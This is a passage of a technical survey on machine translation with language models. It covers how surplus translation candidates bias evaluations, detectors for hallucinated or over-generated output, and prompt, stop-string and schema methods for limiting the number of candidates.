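Counting good candidates instead of averaging them creates the opposite bias. Under greedy decoding, OLMo-32B produced 187,498 candidates that scored 5 or better, the most of any model. Gemma4-31B, by far the better translator, produced 118,689. OLMo-32B produced more only because it wrote more than five times as many candidates, although a much smaller share of them passed. A collection of every translation that scored 5 or better would take 29% of its entries from OLMo-32B and 19% from Gemma4-31B.

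Giving every source text the same weight is a simple way to avoid both problems. A researcher can average the scores within each completion, or score one position that every completion has, and then average across source texts. If long replies are more common in some languages, averaging within each language first also keeps those languages from dominating the result.

### Why choosing the best candidate rewards a surplus

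When an application keeps only the best candidate, a surplus is an advantage. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being usable, independently of the others. The chance that a set of *k* candidates contains at least one usable translation is then 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five candidates and 97% for sixteen. A model that ignores the limit would look much better than one that obeys it, even though their individual translations are equally good.

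Giving more candidates is an advantage even within the limit. Under the same assumptions, a model that stops at two candidates has a 36% chance of offering a usable one, just over half the chance of a model that gives all five. A fair comparison therefore needs to score the same number of candidates from every model, for instance by taking the best of the first two.

Real candidates aren't independent, so the true advantage is smaller. Successive revisions often share the same misunderstanding, and some are exact copies. If all sixteen candidates were identical, the chance of a usable one would still be 20%. Removing duplicates before choosing gives a more accurate count of distinct candidates, but it doesn't remove shared errors.

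The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize the usable candidate. Automatic metrics make mistakes, and a longer list makes at least one mistake more likely. Suppose a metric wrongly gives an excellent score to 2% of bad translations. The chance that at least one bad candidate receives such a score is 10% with five bad candidates and 28% with sixteen. If the same metric both chooses the candidate and evaluates the result, the mistake looks like an improvement.

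In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking for the WMT translation competition may favor systems that rerank candidates. Some of these systems choose a candidate using quality estimation, while others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the candidate that agrees best with the rest of the set. To reduce the bias, the organizers combined several metrics with scores from two language models. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because metrics tend to agree with each other and some teams had trained their systems on the same kind of language-model score.

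The human evaluation showed that automatic scores can be misleading. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human evaluators. The paper's summary of the system's methods lists preference training but not reranking, so this is evidence about optimizing for metrics in general, not about large sets of candidates. Eleven teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately.

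### When extra translations change a ranking

The distortions above arise when researchers score candidates separately. If a test expects one translation, the evaluation software may instead score the whole reply, including alternatives and comments, as a single translation. Briakou and colleagues made an early systematic study of this problem, using the outputs WMT published in 2024.

Briakou and colleagues examined translations from English into eight languages by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and five models with public weights, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. Each translation prompt included three example translations, so the models had seen the expected format. The researchers looked for three behaviors: refusing to translate, offering several translations, and adding commentary. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the outputs, with a separate prompt for each behavior.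 A manual check found that about 90% of the outputs it flagged were correctly labeled, but this doesn't show how many cases it missed.

Refusal was the most common behavior overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined because of possible copyright or safety problems, while Gemini and Mistral Large tended to decline to translate web addresses, code and similar text. Gemini had the most cases, with slightly more alternatives and commentary than refusals, and GPT-4 and Aya 23 had almost no cases of any kind.

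To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers removed every source segment that had triggered one of these behaviors in any model, which was less than 13% of the segments in each language. They compared automatic scores from the predecessor of MetricX-24 before and after the removal. Gemini was in the top group of statistically similar systems for two of the eight languages before, and for six after. Only the Chinese ranking stayed the same.

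Removing about 13% of the Czech segments improved Gemini's average from 2.73 to 1.71 (lower is better) but barely changed GPT-4's, which went from 2.34 to 2.36. Gemini must therefore have averaged between 9 and 10 on the removed segments, compared with roughly 2 for GPT-4. This suggests that the segments were not especially hard to translate, and that Gemini's poor scores on them came mainly from the form of its replies.

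Human evaluation results also changed. Gemini's average error penalty in German fell from 2.20 to 1.36, and Gemini moved from the second group to the first in German and from the third to the second in Spanish. Annotators had most often marked the wordy outputs as additions, omissions or failures to translate, and the penalties for these categories ranged from 5 to 25 points. Two annotators who agreed that a reply contained an unwanted second translation could therefore still give it very different scores.

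Briakou and colleagues conclude that current evaluations unfairly penalize models that write more. That is convincing for replies with a good translation and a useful alternative, but less so for refusals, where the user gets no translation at all. Removing the affected segments forgives both. The researchers didn't repeat the ranking with only the multiple translations removed, so the effect of extra candidates alone is unknown. It would also have been informative to extract the first translation from each reply and score that. (The authors work at Google, which develops Gemini, the model that gained most from the change.)

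### Why short texts suffer most

Short source texts were the main trigger for the alternatives and commentary in the 2024 outputs. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), which tested 27 models on translation and other tasks in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano, also found that over-generation was most damaging on short texts. The paper uses "over-generation" to mean producing far more text than necessary, usually until the maximum length, rather than extra candidates specifically.

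They inspected 100 of GPT-4o's failures by hand and classified 47% as over-generation, 34% as poor instruction-following and 19% as hallucination. These are shares of failures, not of all translations, so over-generation can be a model's most common type of failure even if the model rarely fails. They name the GPT and Llama 4 models as the only ones that consistently gave concise output.

Some of their examples would count as surplus candidates. Given a Cebuano sentence about living in Boston, one model wrote "I'm going to Boston", copied the source sentence and then repeated the wrong translation. Other outputs continued with an explanation in English or an invented conversation.

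The damage was greatest on Tatoeba, a collection of everyday sentences that average 5.9 tokens, compared with about 21 in the other two translation sets. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Miranda and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the output and the reference have in common, in the same order. In its usual form, the score combines the share of the reference that the output covers with the share of the output that matches the reference.

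Suppose a model translates a sentence perfectly and then adds 54 unwanted words. If the sentence has six words, only 10% of the output matches the reference and the combined score is 18 out of 100. If it has 21 words, 28% of the output matches and the score is 44. Because the same amount of extra text lowers the score far more for a short sentence, low scores on short texts don't prove that models over-generate more often on them. Briakou and colleagues provide stronger evidence on that point because they identified the behavior directly.

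Scores this sensitive to format can also give a false impression of what a model knows. On one of the longer sets, Aya Expanse 32B scored 6.7 with no examples in the prompt and 33.7 with one. A single example can't have taught it much Filipino, so unwanted text or the wrong output language must account for much of the lower score.

### How WMT handled model outputs in 2025

For the 2025 competition, the WMT organizers used one script and the same kind of prompt to collect translations from all general language models. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the prompt contained no example translations, the temperature was 0, and each model received a whole document. If a model didn't preserve the paragraph breaks, the script split the document and requested each paragraph separately. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the material as whole documents, compared with 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The organizers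 attribute the failures on whole documents to lost paragraph breaks and limits on how much text a model can process.

The paragraph check should catch some extra translations by accident. If a model translated a seven-paragraph article twice, the output would have fourteen paragraphs and the script would reject it. But if the model offered two alternatives for a phrase within one paragraph, the number of paragraphs would stay the same and the output would pass. The evaluation would then treat both alternatives as part of the translation, as it did in 2024.

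Reasoning text can cause errors at the same stage. The organizers switched off reasoning for Qwen3-235B "to prevent collection errors" but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They don't describe the errors, but one example could be reasoning text ending up in the translation field.

Teams that entered their own systems had to run a verification program before submitting. It checked that the team had translated every document in a chosen language, that the paragraph boundaries were correct and that no special test material was missing. None of these checks counted alternative translations. A team could generate hundreds of candidates internally, as reranking systems do, and submit only the one it selected.

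The new test material may have reduced the problem more than the checks did. The 2024 set included fragments such as "more miniature stuff", for which Gemini offered two German versions. In 2025 the organizers aimed for segments of about 100 words and supplied them as parts of whole documents. They wanted to balance the test and provide context, but the change also removed much of the ambiguity that had triggered extra translations. A low rate of alternatives on such texts wouldn't show how the same models handle a button label or a three-word message.

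## Detecting noisy and hallucinated candidates

Software can discard or mark bad candidates once it has extracted them. Most detectors compare one candidate with its source, so only a count can show that a good translation is the sixth when the limit was five. Detectors can show whether the extra text is worth keeping, but each catches only some kinds of fault.

### What there is to detect

Researchers first classified hallucinations in conventional translation systems. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) uses two main types, detached (unrelated to the source) and oscillatory (repetitive). In tests of over 100 translation directions, M2M-100, a family of conventional models, hallucinated most in languages with little training data and when translating out of English.

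Guerreiro and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which failed differently. These models wrote in the wrong language, added text or didn't translate at all, but almost never repeated a phrase over and over. The main detector for detached hallucinations, ALTI+, measures how much the source contributed to the model's predictions. It needs access to the model's internals, so they couldn't use it on the GPT models.

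Vasileva and Sim divide over-generation by language models into four types:

- Oscillatory output repeats tokens to an extreme, such as an Italian text with "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times in a row.
- Detached output has almost nothing from the source. They include refusals here.
- Partially detached output contains a translation and a chunk of other text, such as the heading "Translation into Italian:".
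- Minimally detached output is a largely correct translation with a couple of plausible words added.

A good surplus candidate in its own tags belongs to none of these types. If a missing tag merges it with the previous candidate, the result looks partially detached, although both halves may be good translations.

The types can be hard to separate in languages a model handles poorly. Bansal and colleagues, in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), read language-model translations into English from languages such as Dinka and Kanuri. Some outputs were random, some were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and some translated the sentence and then added invented content. A detector that checks only whether the source's meaning is present could accept the last kind.

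### The 450-token flag

The simplest detector is a length limit. Marmonier and colleagues flagged every candidate longer than 450 tokens, mainly to stay safely under the 512-token maximum of two models behind their literalness index. They add that the limit also removed hallucinations and formatting errors.

They call the number of flags on the two OLMo models disproportionately high, but whether it is depends on what the flags are divided by. The table's last column shows how many translations exceeded the limit when the models translated each segment only once, with reasoning on.

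| Model | Flags, greedy decoding | Share of candidates | Flags per 100 completions | Flags on single translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-32B-SFT | 19,072 | 7.1% | 36.8 | 91 |
| OLMo-32B | 3,592 | 0.4% | 6.9 | 408 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,880 | 1.9% | 5.6 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,664 | 1.1% | 3.2 | 85 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1,536 | 1.0% | 3.0 | none listed |
| Gemma4-E4B | 58 | under 0.1% | 0.1 | none listed |

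OLMo-32B's share of flagged candidates was about twice as high (0.8%) when it wrote only one translation per segment, so overlong text is not specific to its surplus candidates. The SFT version's flag rate stands out, whether calculated per candidate or per completion.

Most flags probably fell on completions from which the program extracted only one candidate. This is inferred from the totals, since the paper doesn't report flags by position. The six models wrote 311,040 greedy completions, but only 283,021 have a usable first candidate after flagged candidates are removed. The difference of 28,019 is close to the total of 28,802 flags.

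The counts for second candidates support the same conclusion. If an ordinary second translation had followed each flagged first one, nearly every completion would have a usable second candidate, but 30,781 don't. The first and second candidates can't both have been flagged in most of these completions, since that would take about 56,000 flags. A typical one probably contains a single, very long extraction, such as a looping translation or a merged chain of revisions. Some may have contained no tagged text, in which case more of the flags fell elsewhere.

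If the inference is right, completions are the better denominator, and OLMo-32B's rate is slightly above Qwen3-8B's. About 37% of the SFT version's completions would have no usable candidate, and the other 32,768 would contain 7.7 candidates on average. Its mean of 5.21 would combine many failed extractions with many replies well over the limit.

A fixed length limit misses most short noise. The headline about Siso's gallery exhibition has nine words, and a model could follow its translation with 150 words of invented detail without reaching 450 tokens. A limit relative to the source's length would catch this. Deleting a flagged merged chain also discards every good translation in it, so it is better to retry extraction on overlong text than to delete it.

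### Repeated phrases

The usual test for oscillation counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence appears in the translation and in the source, and flags the translation if its count is at least two higher. Comparing with the source keeps the test from flagging translations of texts that are meant to repeat, such as song lyrics. Guerreiro and colleagues report that every output the test flagged in an earlier, human-labeled data set was a real oscillation.

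The test is useful for some language models and nearly useless for others. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) applied it to hallucinations from ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, and found that between 58% (Icelandic) and 86% (Chinese) were oscillatory. The GPT models produced almost no oscillatory hallucinations.

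Whether merged candidates pass the threshold depends on how many there are. Suppose no four-word sequence occurs twice in the source. If an extraction contains the same translation twice, its top count is two, only one more than the source's, and it passes. With three copies, the count is three and the test flags it. A program could therefore reject three good revisions as a hallucination because a tag was missing.

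Repetition needs a separate check that compares candidates with each other. If a model writes the same sentence in fifty pairs of tags, each copy passes when checked on its own. Exact copies are easy to find, and removing all but one loses no distinct translations.

### The wrong language

Language identification programs predict a text's language from its letters and words. They can catch an untranslated source sentence or a reply in English, which are common failures when models translate out of English, as in the 54-language test. More than 90% of the wrong-language hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues found were in translations out of English.

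Closely related languages cause false alarms in language identification. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) used the OpenLID program on translations from Croatian into Serbian. OpenLID labeled 4.2% of one model's output as Croatian, but the paper warns that this may be too high because the languages are so similar. Croatian and Serbian are both among the 54 locales, which also include regional pairs such as European and Brazilian Portuguese. A pipeline should accept close relatives of the target language when checking the language, or it will discard good candidates.

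The program also doesn't check meaning, so an invented sentence in fluent Latvian passes. A mostly Latvian candidate with an English remark at the end also passes if the program gives only one label per text.

### Similarity between source and candidate

Sentence encoders convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with the same meaning get similar numbers even in different languages. If a candidate's numbers are far from its source's, the candidate probably isn't a translation of that source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) found that, on a German–English data set with 323 labeled hallucinations, this comparison detected hallucinations better than signals from inside the translation model. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* cites several studies in which such encoders also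 detected hallucinations better than general quality metrics such as COMET.

Tang and colleagues tested the approach on a language model. They used BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts the similarity of source and translation on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and converted its score *B* into a hallucination score of 1 − *B*/5. They flagged translations with a hallucination score of at least 0.5 (*B* of 2.5 or less). Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

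The flags were usually right, but these figures don't measure how many hallucinations the detector missed, because the speakers checked only flagged translations. Across five languages, the detector flagged only 0.127% of ALMA-7B-R's translations of news sentences, and 1.07% when the threshold was lowered to 0.4. Tang and colleagues caution that hallucinations are harder to distinguish from other translations at lower thresholds. Their improved model produced more than three times as many hallucinations when it was trained on data flagged at 0.45 instead of 0.5, which suggests that the extra flags were less reliable.

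Similarity to the source is a poor test for small additions. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE, a widely used encoder, inadequate for detecting a few extra words on the same topic. One added phrase changes the meaning of a long sentence too little to move the score much. Two good translations merged into one candidate should also score well, since both halves mean the same as the source.

A strict similarity filter could also remove good candidates because they are less literal. Marmonier and colleagues checked LaBSE on English idioms with literal and idiomatic translations, joined into groups of three sentences. Fully literal versions had an average similarity of 0.870 and fully idiomatic ones 0.762, although the idiomatic versions were the better translations. Idioms are an extreme case, but the models in their test translated more freely as they revised, so a high cut-off would tend to remove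 later candidates because of the changes that improved them.

Similarity to the source can also help to choose among several candidates. For each sentence on which ALMA-7B-R had hallucinated, Tang and colleagues sampled 40 new translations and kept the one closest to the source by LaBSE. With the best sampling settings, 99.6% of the replacements were no longer flagged as hallucinations. The share actually free of hallucinations may be lower, because BLASER, the detector used, also measures similarity. The 40 translations were also sampled independently, whereas later candidates in a chain of revisions can repeat an earlier error.

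### Unaligned words and quality estimation

Vasileva and Sim ran the most detailed test of detectors on language-model translations, comparing two methods at the translation company Language Weaver. They began because the company's quality estimation model was rating some translations as good even though human translators had found text in them that wasn't in the source.

The first method improves that model, a multilingual encoder trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs in 29 language pairs to predict a quality score between 0 and 2. Vasileva and Sim trained it further on artificial examples of over-generation in 13 language pairs, then set a new threshold for flagging an output.

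The second method, called CheckAlign, looks for words in the translation that correspond to nothing in the source. The program AwesomeAlign first links each source word to its likely counterparts. CheckAlign then flags the translation if two or more consecutive words have no link. A single unlinked word isn't enough, because that happens too often in good translations.

They also combined the methods, flagging an output if either method flagged it. The table gives precision (the share of flags that were correct) and then recall (the share of over-generations found).

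| Test set | Over-generations | Quality model | Word alignment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 language-model outputs | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 |
| Older conventional systems | 380 of 380 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
| Outputs seen during development | 239 of 955 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.75 |
| Automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
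| Artificial introductory phrases | 695 of 695 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Small additions | 22 of 197 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| All data | 1,483 of 7,264 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.88 |

The overall results also include 92 outputs from a customer trial, where the quality model did better than alignment and the two together found every over-generation. Overall F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.50 for the quality model, 0.76 for alignment and 0.82 for the combination.

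The quality model misses two thirds of the over-generations but is almost always right when it flags something. Alignment finds many more but raises more false alarms. Combining the two works well because they miss different cases.

The overall scores probably overstate how well detection would work in real use. Nearly half the over-generations are artificial phrases such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian:", and alignment found all 695 of them. Without them, recall would be roughly 43% for the quality model, 57% for alignment and 76% for the combination. Two of the sets also contain only over-generations, so false alarms were impossible and precision could only be 1.00. In one of these sets, from older German–English systems, the same sentence about friendly and helpful staff appears as the output 104 times.

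The WMT24 set also makes the task easier because its examples come from the two ends of the quality scale. Vasileva and Sim took its over-generations from outputs that human annotators had scored between 0 and 10, and its normal examples from outputs with a perfect 100. Most candidates in a real pipeline fall in between. On the outputs seen during development, which are a harder test, alignment wrongly flagged 44% of the normal translations.

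### Small additions and correct expansions

The hardest set, small additions, has 197 Italian translations, 22 of them labelled as having a few added words. CheckAlign found 17 of the 22 but also flagged 59 translations without that label, so its precision was 17/(17 + 59), or 0.22.

Most of the false alarms came from alignment errors and ordinary differences between languages. In one, "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" became "i bambini avranno a disposizione 56 pezzi". The Italian uses three words for "get", and the program failed to link them all. Another is harder to judge because the translation of "we're keeping our fingers crossed" added "e speriamo" ("and we hope"), which spells out the idiom but is also extra text.

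Some flagged additions are ones a good human translator would make, a practice known as explicitation. One model expanded "NSW" in "NSW government architect" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers. Others translated "A&E" as "pronto soccorso" (emergency department) and "Al's was around the corner" as a sentence about Al's shop. Vasileva and Sim found these examples in outputs from 2025. In the test set's 2023 translations, only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation. Correct expansions therefore explain little of the 0.22, though they may matter more with newer models.

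Telling such an expansion from an invention can require knowledge of the world. Both "North Korea's" in the missile example and "New South Wales" appear in an aligner's output as consecutive words without a link. But the abbreviation NSW already specifies the place, while "its" doesn't specify the country.

Vasileva and Sim attribute the five misses to the two-word minimum, because each addition was a single word, such as "mozzafiato" ("breathtaking"), added to describe a sea view. But another of their examples, "e luminoso" ("and bright"), has two words, so the aligner may have linked one of them to a word in the source. A minimum of one word would catch more additions but produce too many false alarms.

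Precision also depends on how common the fault is. CheckAlign detected 77% of the small additions and wrongly flagged 34% of the other translations. With the same error rates, precision would be about 50% if three in ten candidates had an addition and about 2% if one in a hundred did. A detector that works on a bad model's output can therefore be useless on the output of a better model, where additions are rarer.

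### Comparison with a reference

If a human translation is available, a program can flag candidates that have almost nothing in common with it. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation* counts translations that score below 10 out of 100 on chrF2, a measure of shared character sequences. This catches severe failures with little computation, but the paper notes that it can't distinguish hallucinations from text in the wrong language. Overlong hallucinations can even raise a whole test set's score on BLEU, a word-overlap score, because BLEU penalizes translations that are too short.

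The MetricX-24 cut-off of 5 used by Marmonier and colleagues is much stricter. They wanted to keep hallucinations out of their analysis of literalness and accepted losing some good translations. A cut-off that rejects even some professional translations may be acceptable in a study with hundreds of thousands of candidates, but not in a pipeline that must return at least one translation per sentence.

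Outside of testing there is usually no reference translation, so quality estimation has to detect bad candidates without one. The 2023 paper warns that modern quality estimation metrics can give some hallucinations high scores. It also points to minimum Bayes risk decoding, which helps because hallucinations tend to differ from one another and so rarely agree with the other candidates. This works for independent samples, but in a chain of revisions, fifty copies of one invented sentence would agree perfectly, so duplicates must be removed first.

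### Language models as judges

A language model can also check a candidate against its source and report errors. Vasileva and Sim cite a 2024 study in which language models detected hallucinations better than BLASER in widely used languages and about as well in others, though the translations came from conventional systems. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) found that results varied widely between the models used as judges.

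The prompt in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tells the judge to mark additional text or an "alternative secondary translation" as a major error and to give the positions of its first and last characters. A program could use those positions to extract the second version and keep it as a separate candidate. The severity rating is less useful here because a correct alternative gets the same rating as a serious mistranslation.

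A judge's definition of hallucination can also greatly change the reported rate. *Finding the Translation Switch* used a language-model judge with a broad definition and reported rates of 19% in Chinese and 42% in Arabic for the small model Gemma-2-2B on texts from WMT24++. Tang and colleagues reported 0.46% for ALMA-7B-R in Chinese. The two studies used different models and texts as well as different definitions.

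Judges that mark individual errors can complement a single quality score. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used both to check translated test questions. The judge marked the most accuracy errors in the data sets that had low scores from the metric xCOMET. This comparison was between whole data sets, so it doesn't prove that the judge and xCOMET would reject the same candidates.

Another option, which may take less compute, is a small model that labels each word. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) trained one for Sinhala–English by deliberately corrupting translations, for example by swapping names, changing numbers or reversing who did what to whom. Length, repetition and language checks can easily miss fluent errors like these. However, the detector was made for conventional translation systems, and artificial errors may differ from those that language models make.

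### An order of checks

No published test has run all these detectors on several candidates from one completion, so the following order is a judgment based on how much computation they need and the errors they make. The program should first number and count the candidates, because removing any can hide that the model exceeded the limit. It should then run the checks, starting with those that need little computation and rarely reject good text.

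| Order | Check | If a candidate fails | Risk of losing good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty text, copied placeholders, exact duplicates | Discard, keeping one copy of each duplicate | Almost none |
| 2 | Length relative to the source | Try to extract again | High if deleted, because it may hold several translations |
| 3 | Repeated four-word sequences | Try to extract again, then discard | Low |
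| 4 | Language identification | Discard if the language is clearly wrong | Low, except between close relatives |
| 5 | Sentence similarity with a lenient cut-off | Discard | Low, but higher for free translations as the cut-off rises |
| 6 | Quality estimation | Rank lower | Moderate if used as a cut-off |
| 7 | Unaligned words | Send to a person or a language-model judge | High if deleted |

Word alignment would be the worst check to use as an automatic filter, because it wrongly flagged 34% of normal translations in one of Vasileva and Sim's sets and 44% in another. It works much better for showing reviewers where to look. A strict reference-based cut-off is also likely to discard many good candidates, so it suits research rather than a live pipeline.

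Small losses also add up. If five checks each wrongly and independently reject 5% of good candidates, together they reject about 23%. This hardly matters when a sentence has sixteen candidates, but when it has only two, the user may get no translation. A pipeline can avoid that by keeping the highest-ranked candidate, with a warning, even if it fails a check.

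## Ways to keep the number of candidates within the limit

Detectors sort candidates that the model has already written. Keeping the number within the limit requires either getting the model to count better or using a program to count instead. Only a program can guarantee an upper limit, but it doesn't improve the translations.

### Clearer wording and numbered slots

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. The prompt in the 54-language test gave the range once and used the same tags for every candidate. Its last line was an instruction to add nothing after the "final" closing tag, but it didn't specify which tag that was. It would be clearer to number the tags from 1 to 5 and require the reply to end after tag 5 at the latest. The model could then use the tag numbers to track its position instead of counting candidates. This would add a few tokens per candidate.

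Nobody seems to have published a test of numbered tags on translation candidates. About 99% of texts reached the requested length with the visible countdown, which is encouraging, but the countdown controlled length rather than the number of versions. Numbering also risks adding candidates, because five empty slots look like a request for five translations, and a model that would have stopped at three may fill the rest.

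Examples in the prompt might help if the instruction agrees with them. Javorský and colleagues showed models five example translations that were much shorter than their sources. With these examples, Llama 3 70B's German translations averaged 1.12 times the source length without a length instruction, and 0.91 times when the prompt also asked for a shorter translation. By analogy, examples with three candidates each may do little unless the prompt also states the limit.

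Any new wording needs testing on a model that breaks the limit. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.93 candidates in the translation test. When Troshin and colleagues asked the same model for several solutions to a maths problem without naming a number, their program counted 2.81 on average. Qwen3-8B may produce about three candidates by default, in which case a prompt that seems to work on it could have no effect on OLMo-32B.

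### Asking for the translation only

Javorský and colleagues found in their June 2025 study of length control that a short instruction can remove a lot of unwanted text. They had eight models translate from English into German, French and Spanish, with five example translations in each prompt and ten different sets of examples. They compared prompts with and without "output translation only" at the end. They counted an output as over-generated if it contained a line break, because explanations often begin there.

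| Model | Outputs with a line break, no instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0–2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 1–2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 1–3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99–100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 5–12% | 1–3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9–19% | 1–3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29–38% | 15–20% |

The ranges cover the three target languages. Only Mixtral still failed often. The instruction worked so well on the other models that the researchers used it in all their later experiments, where they also discarded anything after the first line break.

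The test measures extra text rather than extra candidates, so an output with two translations on one line passes, while a single translation spread over two lines fails. After the cut, Mixtral's German translations were still about 1.4 times as long as their sources, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the other models, which suggests that some of its extra text came before any line break.

Cutting at a line break can also delete the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B began with "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation:" and put the Spanish translation on a new line. A program that kept only the first line would have lost the translation.

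An instruction to output only the translation suits a request for one candidate. It would conflict with a revision prompt, which requires an assessment after each version. The instruction also doesn't specify how many versions to write.

### Stopping at the fifth closing tag

A program can read the reply as the model writes it, count the closing tags and end the request at the fifth, so that no complete sixth candidate appears. Under greedy decoding, stopping early does not change the first five candidates, because the model chooses each token only from the text before it.

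In the translation test, this method would have avoided the computation for at least 591,327 of OLMo-32B's candidates and for the assessments between them. No one has reported using it there, but its effect on the count follows from how it works.

An ordinary stop string ends generation the first time it appears, so identical tags require a separate counter, but a numbered fifth tag could itself be the stop string. The counter must ignore reasoning text, because if a model tries out five tagged drafts before answering, a counter that includes them ends the request before the answer begins. If the model leaves out a closing tag, the count will be too low, so a token cap is still useful as a backstop.

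### Keeping only the first N

The same cut can also be made after extraction, by keeping the first five candidates and deleting the rest. This works on replies already collected, but it saves no computation.

According to the earlier estimate based on Marmonier and colleagues' counts, this cut would raise the share of the two OLMo models' candidates scoring 5 or better on MetricX-24 from about 25% to about 34%. But it would also delete 55% of all the candidates that passed this threshold, though many of those may be duplicates.

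The loss matters little to a translator who wants a short list of options, but someone who wants the single best translation might do better to rank everything the model wrote, as long as nobody compares that model's best of sixteen with another model's best of three.

### Schemas with a maximum number of items

Many applications ask for output in JSON, a text format for structured data. A schema describes what the JSON must contain, and JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, has keywords for the minimum and maximum number of items in a list. Software can enforce the schema while the model writes, a method called constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output and blocks the rest. With a maximum of five, it blocks the comma after the fifth translation, so the model can only close the list.

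This works only if the software supports item limits. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems in versions from late 2024. Guidance, llama.cpp and Outlines supported minimum and maximum items, but XGrammar, OpenAI and Gemini didn't. Support may have changed since then. *ExtractBench* (2026) reported that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only part of JSON Schema, so a developer has to check whether the version in use supports item limits.

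A tool that officially supports item limits may still be slow to process them or fail to enforce them. Outlines often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process schemas with features such as item limits. XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but in 38 of 43 categories of a standard test suite it allowed at least some output that the schema prohibited. Such a tool could accept a maximum of five translations and still allow a sixth. A simple check is to set the maximum to five and ask for ten.

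Valid form is also a poor indicator of quality. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models both with the schema only in the prompt and with the provider also enforcing it. Enforcement changed the accuracy of the extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. It didn't guarantee valid JSON either. GPT-5.4's share of valid replies fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, while the shares for two Gemini models rose by almost ten points. The comparison used only 115 items, all from audio.

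Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tasks, for example from 80.1% to as much as 83.8% on school maths. But *ExtractBench* warns that accuracy can drop when schemas are large or deeply nested. A list of five strings is a very simple schema, so neither effect is likely to be large for translation.

Setting a minimum number of items can force the model to pad its output. If the minimum is two, the software blocks the closing bracket after the first item, so the model has to write a second even if it has no improvement to make. It may repeat the first translation or make a pointless change. None of the six systems supported the keyword that requires items to differ, and even that keyword would accept two translations that differ by only a comma. A minimum of one avoids the problem.

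The schema also can't limit the number of translations within a string. A model can still add "or, more formally," and a second translation to the same item, and the two will count as one.

### One call per candidate

A program can control the number of candidates by requesting one translation per call. The calls can be independent, or each can include the earlier candidates. A reply may still contain an unwanted alternative, so it helps to tell the model to output only the translation.

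In practice, requesting candidates separately yields too few usable ones rather than too many. Troshin and colleagues wanted five solutions per problem, but their program could read only 4.2 to 5.0 on average when it requested them separately, because some replies lacked the right tags. A program can repeat a failed call, which takes less computation than generating spares for every sentence. Javorský and colleagues recommend the same for translations that miss a length limit.

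The number of candidates is easy to raise with this method, but choosing among them can soon take more work than generating them. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, needed 600 questions in twelve languages. They used a conventional translation model to generate 32 candidates for each question in each language, and had every candidate translated back into English four times to see how well it kept the meaning. Producing the 7,200 finished questions took 230,400 candidates and 921,600 back-translations. The chosen translations had an average similarity to the original of 0.93 out of 1, but this figure is somewhat inflated because they were chosen for similarity.

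### Lists compared with independent samples

Asking for a list in one reply may return the wrong number of translations, so the method needs some advantage to justify that risk. In the first trial in translation, Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence "in [N] different ways". Even the first translation was worse than one from an ordinary prompt, and later translations in the list were worse still. From English into German, the last scored about 3 points below the first on COMET, an automatic quality metric, whereas choosing among 50 independent samples gained only 1.2 points over greedy decoding. They dropped the list method after this preliminary test.

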